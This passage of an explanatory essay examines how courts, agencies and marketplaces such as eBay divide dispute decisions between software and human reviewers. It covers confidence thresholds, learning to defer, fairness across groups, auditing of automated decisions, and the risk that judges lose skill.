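# Human oversight of automated adjudication, and the trade-off between consistent rules and fair outcomes

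## How software decides disputes, and where people come in

Adjudication means deciding a dispute or claim by applying rules to the facts of one case. Judges do it, and so do arbitrators (private decision-makers whom the parties choose), officials who rule on benefit claims, and online marketplace staff who settle disputes between buyers and sellers. Software now does part of this work, and in some places nearly all of it. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026), the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, each within 24 hours. About 90% of them, "we are told", end without any human intervention. Vos had not checked this figure himself, but even if it is only roughly right, eBay resolves far more disputes without human intervention than arise in all of England and Wales. In *Justice for all, justice for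 the accused*, from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he put that total at about 15 million a year, including small disputes.

Government use is harder to measure. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that United States federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". The total covers every kind of use, so it doesn't show how many claims software decides.

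In automated adjudication, human oversight means the points at which a person can review a case and change what happens to it. Institutions differ greatly in where they place those points and in what the person can see and do there.

### Why institutions want automation now

The most obvious reason is the backlog of cases. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that tribunals in the United Kingdom, which hear appeals and claims about matters such as benefits, immigration and employment, had 887,000 open cases at the end of June 2026. That was 16% more than a year earlier and the most since 2013. The total is much higher than the number of separate disputes, because 467,000 of the cases are employment claims filed in groups, often against a single employer. But these grouped claims grew by only 3% over the year, while open social security appeals grew by 63%.

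Courts are also short of money. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recalled in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026) that ten years ago the civil courts of England and Wales ran a surplus of about £100 million a year, which the pandemic wiped out. He doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more judges, and he expects a "tsunami" of small and medium claims from people without lawyers. A chatbot drafts a claim in seconds, while court staff and judges need much longer to read it and reply. He concludes that courts will have to automate their side as well, but thinks voters should decide what to automate.

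AI may already be increasing tribunal caseloads. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, used to receive a little over 30,000 matters a year and expected between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, says "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the principal cause. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), who quote him in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, are more cautious. They say that new legislation and local conditions also affect caseloads, and that it is not yet clear where AI is responsible or how much.

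American court records offer some evidence that AI is leading more people to sue without a lawyer. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports on a study by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 to 2026. The share of cases with a self-represented party held at about 11% until 2022 and then rose, and these cases now involve more motions each. FindLaw adds that 18% of the complaints sampled from 2026 tested positive for AI use. The timing is consistent with AI contributing to the rise, but people who used AI to write their complaints might have sued anyway.

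### One late parcel, from filing to appeal

An invented case helps show where software can act. Anna pays £80 for a pushchair that the seller promises to deliver by 1 June. It arrives on 12 June, eleven days late. The rule gives a buyer a full refund if goods arrive more than seven days late and the buyer claims within 30 days of delivery. Anna claims on 17 July, 35 days after delivery, having spent most of that time in hospital.

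She begins with an online form. Software can ask questions in order, reject incomplete answers and turn an angry paragraph into a claim that the other side can answer. In a 2016 report on the civil courts, Briggs proposed something close to this, an online court with automated triage to help people without lawyers formulate simple claims. A pilot of online money claims opened in the county court the following year. The form's boxes also determine, less visibly, which facts enter the process. If there is a box for the delivery date but none for "why are you late?", the hospital may never come up.

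The next step is to gather the facts. Software can fetch the courier's tracking record and the date of payment without help. Longer files used to need a human reader, but courts have begun to experiment with language models for this work. *Japan's Top Court to Test AI Use in Civil Trials* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Japan's Supreme Court has asked for some 60 million yen to test whether AI can draft summaries of the record and lists of the points in dispute, using the files of settled lawsuits. No one there is proposing that the software pick the winner, but a list of disputed points influences whoever reads it, and they can easily overlook a fact it omits when deciding the case.

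Then someone, or something, has to apply the rule. Three kinds of software do this quite differently:

- **Coded rules** are conditions that a programmer writes out in advance: if the delay exceeds seven days and the claim came within 30, pay. The same entries always give the same result, and Anna loses.
- **Statistical models** estimate an outcome from patterns in past cases, for instance the likelihood that a claim with these features succeeds. If late claims have nearly always failed, Anna's score will be poor, whatever her reason for being late.
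- **Language models**, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text in response to text. They can take in Anna's own account, hospital included, and write out a reasoned decision, but small changes of wording in their instructions can change the answer.

The decision is a separate step, because a computed result binds nobody until an institution gives it effect. eBay can do this automatically, but judges in England and Wales may not. In October 2026 the judiciary there issued a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Its central limit, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), is that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work.

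Anna can then appeal, if there is someone to hear the appeal. Software could sort or summarise the appeals, but this is the step where people insist most firmly on human judgment. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), Vos accepted that a government may use AI to decide the amount of somebody's pension. He treated a final judicial decision differently because it is the citizen's last chance to challenge the pension decision.

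All this takes time. The median small claim in the county court took 41 weeks from issue to trial in the spring of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). In a dispute over an £80 pushchair, a decision within 24 hours is clearly attractive, even if it is somewhat worse.

### Three ways of dividing the work

Institutions combine these steps in three main ways, which differ in practice by who has to notice that Anna was in hospital.

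Under **automated determination with appeal to a person**, the software's decision takes effect without anyone considering the case. Anna gets her refusal within minutes, and it stands if she does nothing. She has to learn that she can appeal, work out that the hospital stay might count, and decide that £80 is worth another form. The institution saves money on everybody who does not appeal, including people who were wrongly refused and gave up.

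People who do appeal can have a good chance of success. In the UK's social security tribunal, 60% of the cases cleared at a hearing between April and June 2026 ended with the original benefit decision revised in the claimant's favour. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* does not show which of the original decisions were made by software. People with strong cases are also presumably more likely to appeal, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of the error rate in benefit decisions generally. Still, it suggests that human review is often more than a formality.

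Lawyers see automated adjudication differently when the parties consent to it. In *AI in Arbitration*, from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Vos was not unduly worried about parties who choose a wholly machine-made arbitration, unlike litigants on whom a court imposes a machine's decision. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*, Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, goes a little further and thinks automated determination might become acceptable for low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree to it.

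**Escalation of atypical cases** brings a person in partway through the process. Software decides routine cases, where the rule and the intake form anticipate all the relevant facts. If it detects a relevant fact that they do not anticipate, it treats the case as atypical and sends it to a human decider. When this works, Anna need not know anything about appeals, because somebody reads about the hospital before any refusal goes out. The weakness is that the software may miss such a fact. A system that checks only the dates will see that Anna's claim is five days out of time and refuse it as a routine late claim.

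Under **draft-and-review**, a person sees every case. Software writes a proposed decision, and the person approves, edits or rejects it. Changing or rejecting the software's output is an override. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for small construction disputes works this way. The reviewer has to notice what matters in a case, possibly from a draft that leaves the hospital out. This method saves time only if checking a draft is quicker than writing a decision, so every minute of careful checking reduces the saving. Vos says the problem he finds most difficult is where to draw the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. If a judge receives 1,000 proposed decisions, Vos expects the pressure of time and money to lead the judge to approve them.

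Real systems mix these arrangements. A platform might decide most refunds automatically, send unusual ones to staff who work from a machine draft, and allow appeals. It still matters which treatment each case got, because "a human is involved" is true of all three arrangements and Anna learns almost nothing from hearing it.

### The dog, the parrot and the sign on the door

Lawyers have long argued over questions like whether the hospital should count when the rule gives 30 days. A restaurant offers a simpler example than a court. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave people and language models a story in which four customers arrive at a restaurant. The management has put up a notice, "Dogs are forbidden", to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers.

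| Customer | Do the words of the rule cover the case? | Would entry defeat the rule's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with a noisy pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh, with a friend | No | No |

Vicky's and Josh's cases are easy. The rule covers too much, because it shuts out Louis's dog (a guide dog in an earlier version of the story), which disturbs nobody. It also covers too little, as the parrot shows.

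"Dogs are forbidden" and Anna's 30 days are both **rules**, norms whose conditions are settled before a case arises. The restaurant could instead have used a **standard**, such as "no animals that unreasonably disturb other guests". What a standard requires is settled only when somebody applies it, so the person at the door would have to judge how much squawking is unreasonable. Coded software handles rules well and standards badly, because nobody can write "unreasonably" as a comparison of two numbers. A language model will produce an answer under either, which is a large part of why people now discuss automating decisions that older programs couldn't make.

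**Formalism** means deciding by the text of the rule and by precedent, even where the result defeats the rule's purpose or seems unjust. A formalist at the door turns Louis away and shows Paula to her table. If a colleague turned away another guide dog last week, the formalist has a second reason to refuse Louis. There are serious arguments for and against formalism, and those for it get stronger as more people apply the rule at more doors, though it sounds perverse in a restaurant.

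**Equity** means departing from a general rule because it gives an unjust result in the case at hand. Louis can come in with his dog, while the ban still applies to Vicky. In English law, the word also names a historic body of doctrine, which the Australian judge Sir Frank Kitto, whom Vos quotes, called "the saving supplement and complement of the Common Law". Equity in the general sense fits Louis's case better than Paula's. Letting him in barely affects the restaurant. Keeping Paula out means enforcing a ban that she could not have read on the door, so it is somewhat unfair to her to fix the gap in the rule by excluding her.

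**Substantive fairness** means that the outcome is just, given all the relevant circumstances. A restaurant can apply its rule equally to everyone and still treat Louis unfairly, as when it turns away every dog, including the one he needs. A fair outcome can also conflict with the rule's purpose. If Louis's dog barks through lunch, both the text and the purpose of the rule count against him, but he still needs the dog, and many people would still let him stay.

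Anna is in roughly the same position as Louis. Another buyer, Ben, might also claim on day 35, but because he forgot. Software can treat like cases alike regardless of which official is on duty or how long the queue is, and by the dates, Anna's and Ben's cases are identical. Institutions keep people in the process because some cases that match on the form differ in other ways. If an official waives the deadline for Anna, buyers like Ben will reasonably ask what it is for, and if it is waived for everyone who gives a reason, it is no longer a deadline. If nobody can waive it, Anna loses her £80 because she was ill. The question behind all three arrangements is how to divide the work between software and people so that both cases come out right, which depends first on whether anything in the process can distinguish them.

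## How cases are sorted between software and people

Institutions choose which cases a person should see in several ways. The simpler methods restrict what software may decide, or send a case to a person when a known warning sign appears. More elaborate methods use an estimate of how likely the software is to be right, and sometimes of how well a person would do instead. Large systems tend to combine these methods.

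### Eligibility limits and exception flags

Eligibility limits determine which disputes software may decide, and they apply before anyone considers who is in the right. An institution can confine software to one type of dispute, cap the sum at stake, require both sides to agree to let software decide, or accept only disputes that documents can settle. A documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is lying. A cap on value limits the harm any one mistake can do.

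Institutions can also narrow the remedy. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, imagine a phone whose faulty battery starts a fire in the buyer's home and burns the family. eBay's process can refund the price of the phone, but the buyer has to pursue claims for the house and the injuries elsewhere, for instance in court. That leaves eBay to decide only whether the phone matched its description, which software has some hope of answering.

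These limits sort cases by category and hardly at all by difficulty. A dispute over an £80 pushchair that arrived late is about as eligible as a dispute can be, regardless of what happened to Anna in the meantime.

Exception flags stop automatic handling when the details of a case match a condition that a programmer has listed, such as a missing tracking number, a claimant under 18, or the word "hospital" in a message. Flags are easy to set up and explain, but they catch only the exceptions that somebody thought of. If "hospital" is on the list, Anna reaches a person, but a buyer who spent the month nursing a dying parent at home may not. A language model can search for something broader, such as "any reason outside the buyer's control", which is an improvement if the buyer had somewhere to write the reason.

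### Setting a confidence threshold

Statistical models usually give a probability with each answer, and people can ask a language model to state one. In selective classification, the software answers only when this probability is above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and in adjudication a person decides the case. The software's coverage is the share of cases it answers.

An agency can set the threshold according to its staffing. If it has enough officials for a tenth of its cases, it can send them the tenth with the lowest confidence scores. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose the coverage (the share of cases the software decides) and then use a separate set of cases to find the threshold that produces it. This is practical, but it doesn't show that a tenth is the right share to send to officials. If the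 caseload doubles and the staff doesn't, the threshold has to fall, and some people with doubtful cases lose their human decider because other people filed more claims.

The alternative is to compare costs. Let *p* be the probability that the software is right, *L* the cost of a wrong decision, *c* the cost of human review and *h* the probability that the human gets it wrong. Leaving the case with the software carries an expected error cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Sending it to a person costs *c* for certain, plus an expected error cost of *hL*. So the institution should escalate when

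(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *hL*

which is the same as *p* < 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose that a wrong decision costs £500, a review costs £40 and officials get 4% of cases wrong. The expected cost of sending a case to an official is then £60, which is £40 for the review plus £20 for human error. The software's expected error cost exceeds £60 when its chance of being wrong is above 12%, so a case goes to a person when *p*, the software's chance of being right, is below 0.88. At *p* = 0.80, the software's expected error cost is £100, so a review saves £40 on average. At *p* = 0.95, that cost is £25, so a review would add £35 on average.

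The threshold moves a lot when these numbers change:

| Cost of an error | Cost of review | Human error rate | Escalate when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £40 | 4% | 0.88 |
| £5,000 | £40 | 4% | 0.95 |
| £500 | £40 | 15% | 0.77 |
| £80 | £40 | 4% | 0.46 |

The last row shows Anna's case. A program that chooses between yes and no picks the likelier answer, so *p* is never below 0.5. The threshold here is 0.46, so a case of this value never goes to a person. At these review costs and error rates, the same is true of any dispute in which a mistake costs less than about £87.

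The harm from a wrong refusal seems to exceed the price of a pushchair, since Anna may also stop trusting the marketplace. Somebody has to put a figure on that harm, and an institution that counts only its own losses will choose a low one. The harm also depends on the direction of the mistake. A family wrongly refused a benefit may lose its home, while an agency that wrongly pays it for a month loses one month's payment. An agency that takes this seriously will want a higher threshold for refusals than for payments.

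The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If the software gives *p* = 0.9 to a thousand cases, it should be right in about 900 of them, a property statisticians call calibration. Its confidence also has to be lower in the cases it gets wrong, or the threshold will send the wrong cases to people.

Two programs with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Unaided, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach the same target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, about a third more than the 29.6% Sonnet 5 needed. A buyer who compared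 only their accuracy would have missed this difference in staff workload. Chatrath and colleagues chose each review policy on one set of cases and then tested it, unchanged, on others. Courts and agencies should do the same, because a threshold tends to look good on the cases used to choose it.

### Learning to defer

Using a single value of *h* assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and introduced learning to defer, which jointly trains the software to decide cases and to recognize when to pass them on. The training objective counts the software's error on each case it decides and the human's error on each case it passes on. A version with a fixed penalty for each deferral has the same form as the threshold rule, but with a separate *h* for each case. They also prove that if the human's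 expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to ordinary abstention.

A confidence threshold treats two claims alike if the software is equally confident in both, even when only one should go to a person. For example, if two claims both have *L* = £500, *c* = £40 and *p* = 0.80, the software's expected error cost is £100 in each. The first claim concerns a cracked vase with clear photographs. Officials get such claims wrong 2% of the time, so review costs £40 plus an expected £10 in errors, and a person should decide the claim. The second concerns a handbag that may be counterfeit. Officials looking at photographs get these claims wrong 25% of the time, so review costs £40 plus an expected £125 in errors, and the software should decide the claim even though the case is doubtful.

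Madras and colleagues argue that sending more of a group's cases to an official who is biased against that group makes outcomes less fair, even if the software is less sure about those cases. In their experiments, deferring cases to people improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, but the human decision-makers were simulated.

I would expect adjudication to be a hard place to use this.

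Estimating *h* for each kind of case requires records of both reviewers' decisions and the correct answers. In a legal dispute, often nobody knows the correct answer, only what a later decision-maker said. Reviewers also leave and are replaced. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that needs no retraining when the experts change. It uses conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of plausible answers instead of one, with a larger set indicating more uncertainty. The method does not solve the problem of missing correct answers.

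Deferral also gives the whole case to either the machine or the human, which works poorly when each has only part of the relevant information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task in which the right answer depends on two yes-or-no facts. The machine sees one fact and the human sees the other. Even a sorter that always picks whichever of them is right fails on some cases, because sometimes both are wrong. Solving the task requires combining the two facts before anyone decides.

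### When the software is confident and wrong

A more basic weakness of confidence thresholds is that the software computes *p* only from what is in the file. Suppose that of 1,000 claims filed after the deadline, 990 deserve refusal and ten come from people like Anna, who had a good reason that the form has no box for. A program that refuses all 1,000 with *p* = 0.99 is perfectly calibrated. With the £500 figures, its expected error cost is £5 a case, far below the £60 that a review costs, so it sends none of the claims to a person and wrongly refuses all ten.

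A more capable model would not help, since the ten look exactly like the 990 on file. Learning to defer would not help much either. In Madras and colleagues' set-up, the human may have information that the software lacks, but the software still has to use its own file to choose which cases to pass on. It could learn to defer every late claim, but that would send a person the 990 claims that should fail along with Anna's.

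Sending low-confidence cases to a person catches those that are hard to decide on the recorded facts, but it misses atypical cases that look easy because the decisive fact is missing from the record. The easiest fix is therefore to add one open question to the intake form, such as "Is there anything else that explains the delay?" The answer would distinguish Anna's case from Ben's, provided that a person or a language model reads it.

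### Uneven results between groups

Even with every relevant fact on file, abstention can help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, a shortcut gives the right answer for most cases. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, for example, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

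Letting the models abstain raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the group with the worst starting accuracy did not always benefit. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, letting the model skip half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the model's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong. An adjudication model could fail in the same way. If most people who miss a deadline simply forgot, the model may learn to treat lateness as a sign of a bad claim, and give its most confident wrong answers about claimants who were late because they were ill.

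Recent work has found that software can also refer too many cases from a minority to people. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up 3.21% of the training images. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. In a separate experiment, such a lopsided mix also made human reviewers less accurate. The minority in this study was a diagnosis, but *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the same problem affects small social groups. Software has less data about these groups and is therefore less confident about their cases, so it abstains on them more often when it uses a confidence threshold.

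If the software is too confident about a minority's cases, it decides them badly and no one reviews the decisions. If its confidence is low, members of the minority wait longer and depend more on which official they get. Whether that delay and variation harm them depends on the human process. Anna would be delighted to have a person decide her case, but a loan applicant who waits three weeks for a moody loan officer might not be.

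Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that a system in which a person makes every decision can be unlawful if that person sees the model's prediction only when the model is fairly certain. Two equally creditworthy applicants may go through different processes because the model has less data on one applicant's group, so a certainty threshold that is neutral on its face could breach the UK's Equality Act 2010. They would prefer to show the official every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow, but they leave open whether this leads to better decisions. Their cases, on credit and reoffending, are hypothetical, so courts may disagree. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

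The best-supported fix is to retrain the model before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to perform about equally well on all groups, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. This requires group labels during training, and an agency may not hold data on its claimants' ethnicity or health, or may not want to. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* describes a method that abstains only where the data give enough evidence against both possible answers, however confident the model is. None of these experiments used legal claims, so an institution has to measure the gap between groups in its own caseload.

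### eBay's 60 million disputes

eBay is the standard example of sorting on a large scale, and the figures that Vos repeated in 2026 are old. Rule (2010), in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, gave both of them: more than 60 million disputes a year, with 90% "resolved entirely by software". Colin Rule ran online dispute resolution for eBay and PayPal at the time, so he was in a good position to know. But his slides contain no breakdown, and later repetitions add little. When Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, used the 60 million figure again, he cited a BBC news story from 2015.

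The disputes eBay counted included complaints by sellers that a winning bidder had not paid. According to Del Duca and colleagues, one fully automated process handled "tens of millions" of these a year. The seller reported the item, and the buyer could pay, show that payment had already gone through, or ask to cancel. If that failed, the seller could give the buyer a strike, and eBay suspended buyers who received too many strikes in a short time. Much of this is closer to sending reminders than to adjudication, because a buyer who pays after a prompt ends the dispute without anyone deciding it. Rule's slides describe the majority of all cases as "resolved amicably", so the 90% cannot mean that software ruled on 54 million contested claims.

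A buyer could appeal against a strike by filling in a form, and eBay automatically granted every first appeal without telling buyers. Only a second appeal reached a person. Rule reports that 98% of appeals concerned a first strike, which left "a few thousand" for staff each year, although the 2014 article he co-wrote puts the number at "tens of thousands". This makes sense under the threshold rule, because wrongly forgiving one strike does almost no harm, while reading an appeal takes somebody several minutes.

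The process no longer exists in that form. In *New cancel function for unpaid items* (2021), eBay told UK sellers that they would no longer have to file unpaid-item claims and could instead cancel the order after five days. These claims made up a large part of the old total, so 60 million is not a reliable figure for eBay's present caseload, and the comparison with the courts of England and Wales is weaker than it first appears.

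Buyers' complaints are closer to Anna's case, and eBay involved people more in handling them. The buyer chose a reason from a series of forms, and software wrote the opening message to the seller. Rule says that eBay gave the buyer no open text box at this stage because angry first messages spoiled negotiations. That is a sensible way to promote settlement, but it also removes a place for the buyer to mention facts the forms don't cover. If the two sides did not settle, the buyer could escalate after three business days, and customer support staff decided who was right.

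Software has since taken over some of these decisions. ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015) reported that eBay had confirmed that algorithms settled some cases that met specific criteria. eBay's *Help a buyer with an item they didn't receive* lists criteria of this kind for its Australian site, as of August 2026. eBay responds automatically to a missing-parcel claim if the order is worth no more than $750, the seller bought a postage label on eBay within the stated handling time, and the carrier scanned the parcel at least once before the latest estimated delivery date. The seller then doesn't have to reply, and owes no refund if the parcel never arrives. These rules are narrower than in mid-2025, when eBay accepted tracked parcels from any "protected integrated carrier".

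For other claims, the seller has to prove delivery. The address on the tracking record must show at least a suburb or postcode that matches the order, so a parcel sent to a different address nearby can count as proof. In early 2026, Elliott Advocacy's *eBay's buyer protection loophole leaves a customer empty-handed* reported that Joe Burley, a Californian, paid $152 for a mini PC that never came. By his account, the seller had sent a parcel to a different address in the same ZIP code. His security cameras showed no delivery, and the postal service told him that the parcel was not even addressed to him. eBay refused the refund because the ZIP code matched, and kept refusing through days of calls, chats and emails. It paid within days of a consumer journalist's enquiry, without explaining why. This is one customer's version, but it fits the published rule well. The recorded data showed a routine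 delivery, so a program would have had no reason to flag the case.

### Auditing the cases that nobody saw

Mistakes like this stay hidden because people see only the cases that reach them. An institution can check for them by having officials decide afresh a random sample of the cases that software handled alone, preferably before they see the software's answer.

If officials audit 300 cases and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce 300 correct cases in a row only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 such cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If officials find one error among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

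Reviewing 300 cases at £40 each costs £12,000, or 12p per decision for an agency that automates 100,000 decisions. But an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 wrong decisions in that caseload. The auditors also miss errors, and if they spot only half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the true rate below 2% rather than below 1%.

Small groups need their own samples. A group that makes up 2% of claimants will contribute about six cases to a sample of 300. Even if all six were decided correctly, the group's error rate could still be nearly 40%. To give the group the same assurance as everyone else, the agency has to draw a separate sample of 300 cases from that group.

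None of this helps if the file lacks the decisive fact. An official who opens Anna's file sees only a late claim and agrees with the refusal. With Burley's tracking record, the same official would see a delivered parcel and a matching ZIP code. All 300 audited files can look correct even if dozens of the claimants had a good answer that nobody collected. Appeals bring in some of these facts, but only from people who appeal.

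To find the others, auditors have to go outside the file for at least part of the sample, by telephoning claimants to ask why the claim was late or checking the delivery address with the courier. This costs more than £40 a case, and some claimants won't answer. But if 5% of the people the institution refused had a good reason that the form didn't ask about, auditors who completed 50 calls would have about a 92% chance of reaching at least one of them, and the institution could then add the question to the form.

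## What happens when people see only the hard cases

If software gets the routine cases right and every atypical case reaches a person, the institution saves less time than it probably hoped, and its officials end up with a different job from the one they trained for.

### Automating 80% of the cases saves 31% of the time

Imagine an agency whose officials decide 10,000 cases a year. Of these, 8,000 are routine and take ten minutes each, while 2,000 are hard and take 90 minutes each. The routine cases take 1,333 hours in total and the hard ones take 3,000. If software takes over all the routine cases, it handles 80% of the caseload but saves only about 31% of the officials' time.

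The agency therefore still needs seven officials. If it dismisses eight of the ten because "80% is automated", the two who stay have 867 hours together, enough for 578 hard cases. The other 1,422 people wait, and about as many more join them a year later.

More generally, if software takes a share *s* of the cases and a hard case takes *k* times as long as a routine one, the share of time saved is

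*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*)

With *s* = 0.8, the saving is 80% only if hard cases take no longer than routine ones. It is 57% if they take three times as long, 31% if they take nine times as long (as at the agency above) and 17% if they take twenty times as long. Appeals reduce the saving further. If 5% of the 8,000 people with automated decisions appeal to an official, and each appeal takes 90 minutes, the agency loses 600 of the 1,333 hours it saved.

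Hard cases may also be getting longer. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* describes a health service employee who used a chatbot to draft a 282-page claim with 67 allegations. He told the judge that he meant to rely on about a tenth of them, but couldn't say which. This claim is extreme, but judges also report much more paperwork with applications for emergency relief. In the imaginary agency, the whole saving disappears if the average hard case takes 130 minutes instead of 90.

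The change also makes good officials look slow. The average case that reaches a person used to take 26 minutes and now takes 90, so each official closes about 70% fewer cases per hour, even if everybody works as before. A manager with a target based on the old figure will press officials to hurry through the cases that most need their time. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* quotes a similar but broader warning from Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, that managerial objectives may come before the judges' constitutional role if courts buy and evaluate AI mainly for efficiency.

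### Learning to judge by doing the dull work

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation undermines operators' skills. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which usually leaves the difficult ones to a human operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators get worse at work they no longer do. They lose manual skill, and they recall knowledge more slowly when they seldom use it. New operators have a bigger problem, because people acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens.

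Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Lord Sales made much the same argument about lawyers and judges in November 2026. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports his view that junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases until it becomes clear which ones matter, by making bad points and finding out why they are bad, and by having a senior colleague criticise a draft in detail. A firm that gives this work to software may become more productive this year but have no experienced lawyers in ten years. Sales thinks that judges' critical faculties "will atrophy" too if machines do their research, analysis and writing. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling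 the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) quotes him describing the long-term danger of AI as people losing "the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong".

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. According to Legal Cheek, he explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. He could do so because he had spent decades working without ChatGPT. Judges could lose that ability, and Briggs asks how well they would develop, or even keep, their skills if they reviewed drafts instead of writing their own.

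The comparison with a control room is imperfect because an operator may have seconds to take over a failing plant, while a judge can adjourn and look up the law. An experienced judge who is out of practice is therefore probably less dangerous than an experienced operator who is. The argument about newcomers applies much better to courts, because extra time doesn't help somebody who never learned what to look for.

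Sales also suggests that AI might decide some planning, regulatory and welfare cases at first instance, with a human court reviewing the decisions. That arrangement would remove much of the work that reviewing judges learn from. In response, he proposes training a smaller "expert cadre" more intensively, partly without AI.

### What doctors and pilots lose

Nobody seems to have measured whether judges or benefit officials lose skill after working with AI. The closest recent measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen.

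*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a worrying drop over such a short period, but perhaps too fast for loss of skill to be the only cause. The doctors may have seen different patients in the later months, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

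A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
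| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. But once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse afterwards than before, so the doctors apparently neither lost nor gained skill from using AI.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the Norwegian trial, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about any of them. The results suggest that skill can survive a moderate period of working with AI, but the Polish result needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

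Both studies also tested a milder change than most plans for automated adjudication propose. The doctors still steered the camera and looked at the screen every time, whereas an official who never sees routine claims gets no practice at deciding them.

Research on pilots suggests which skills are most at risk. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. Adjudication consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking, so judges' skills could be at risk if the result carries over. But a judge's reasoning is very different from a pilot's navigation, and I would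 treat the comparison as a reason to test judges rather than as a finding about them.

### Losing sight of the ordinary case

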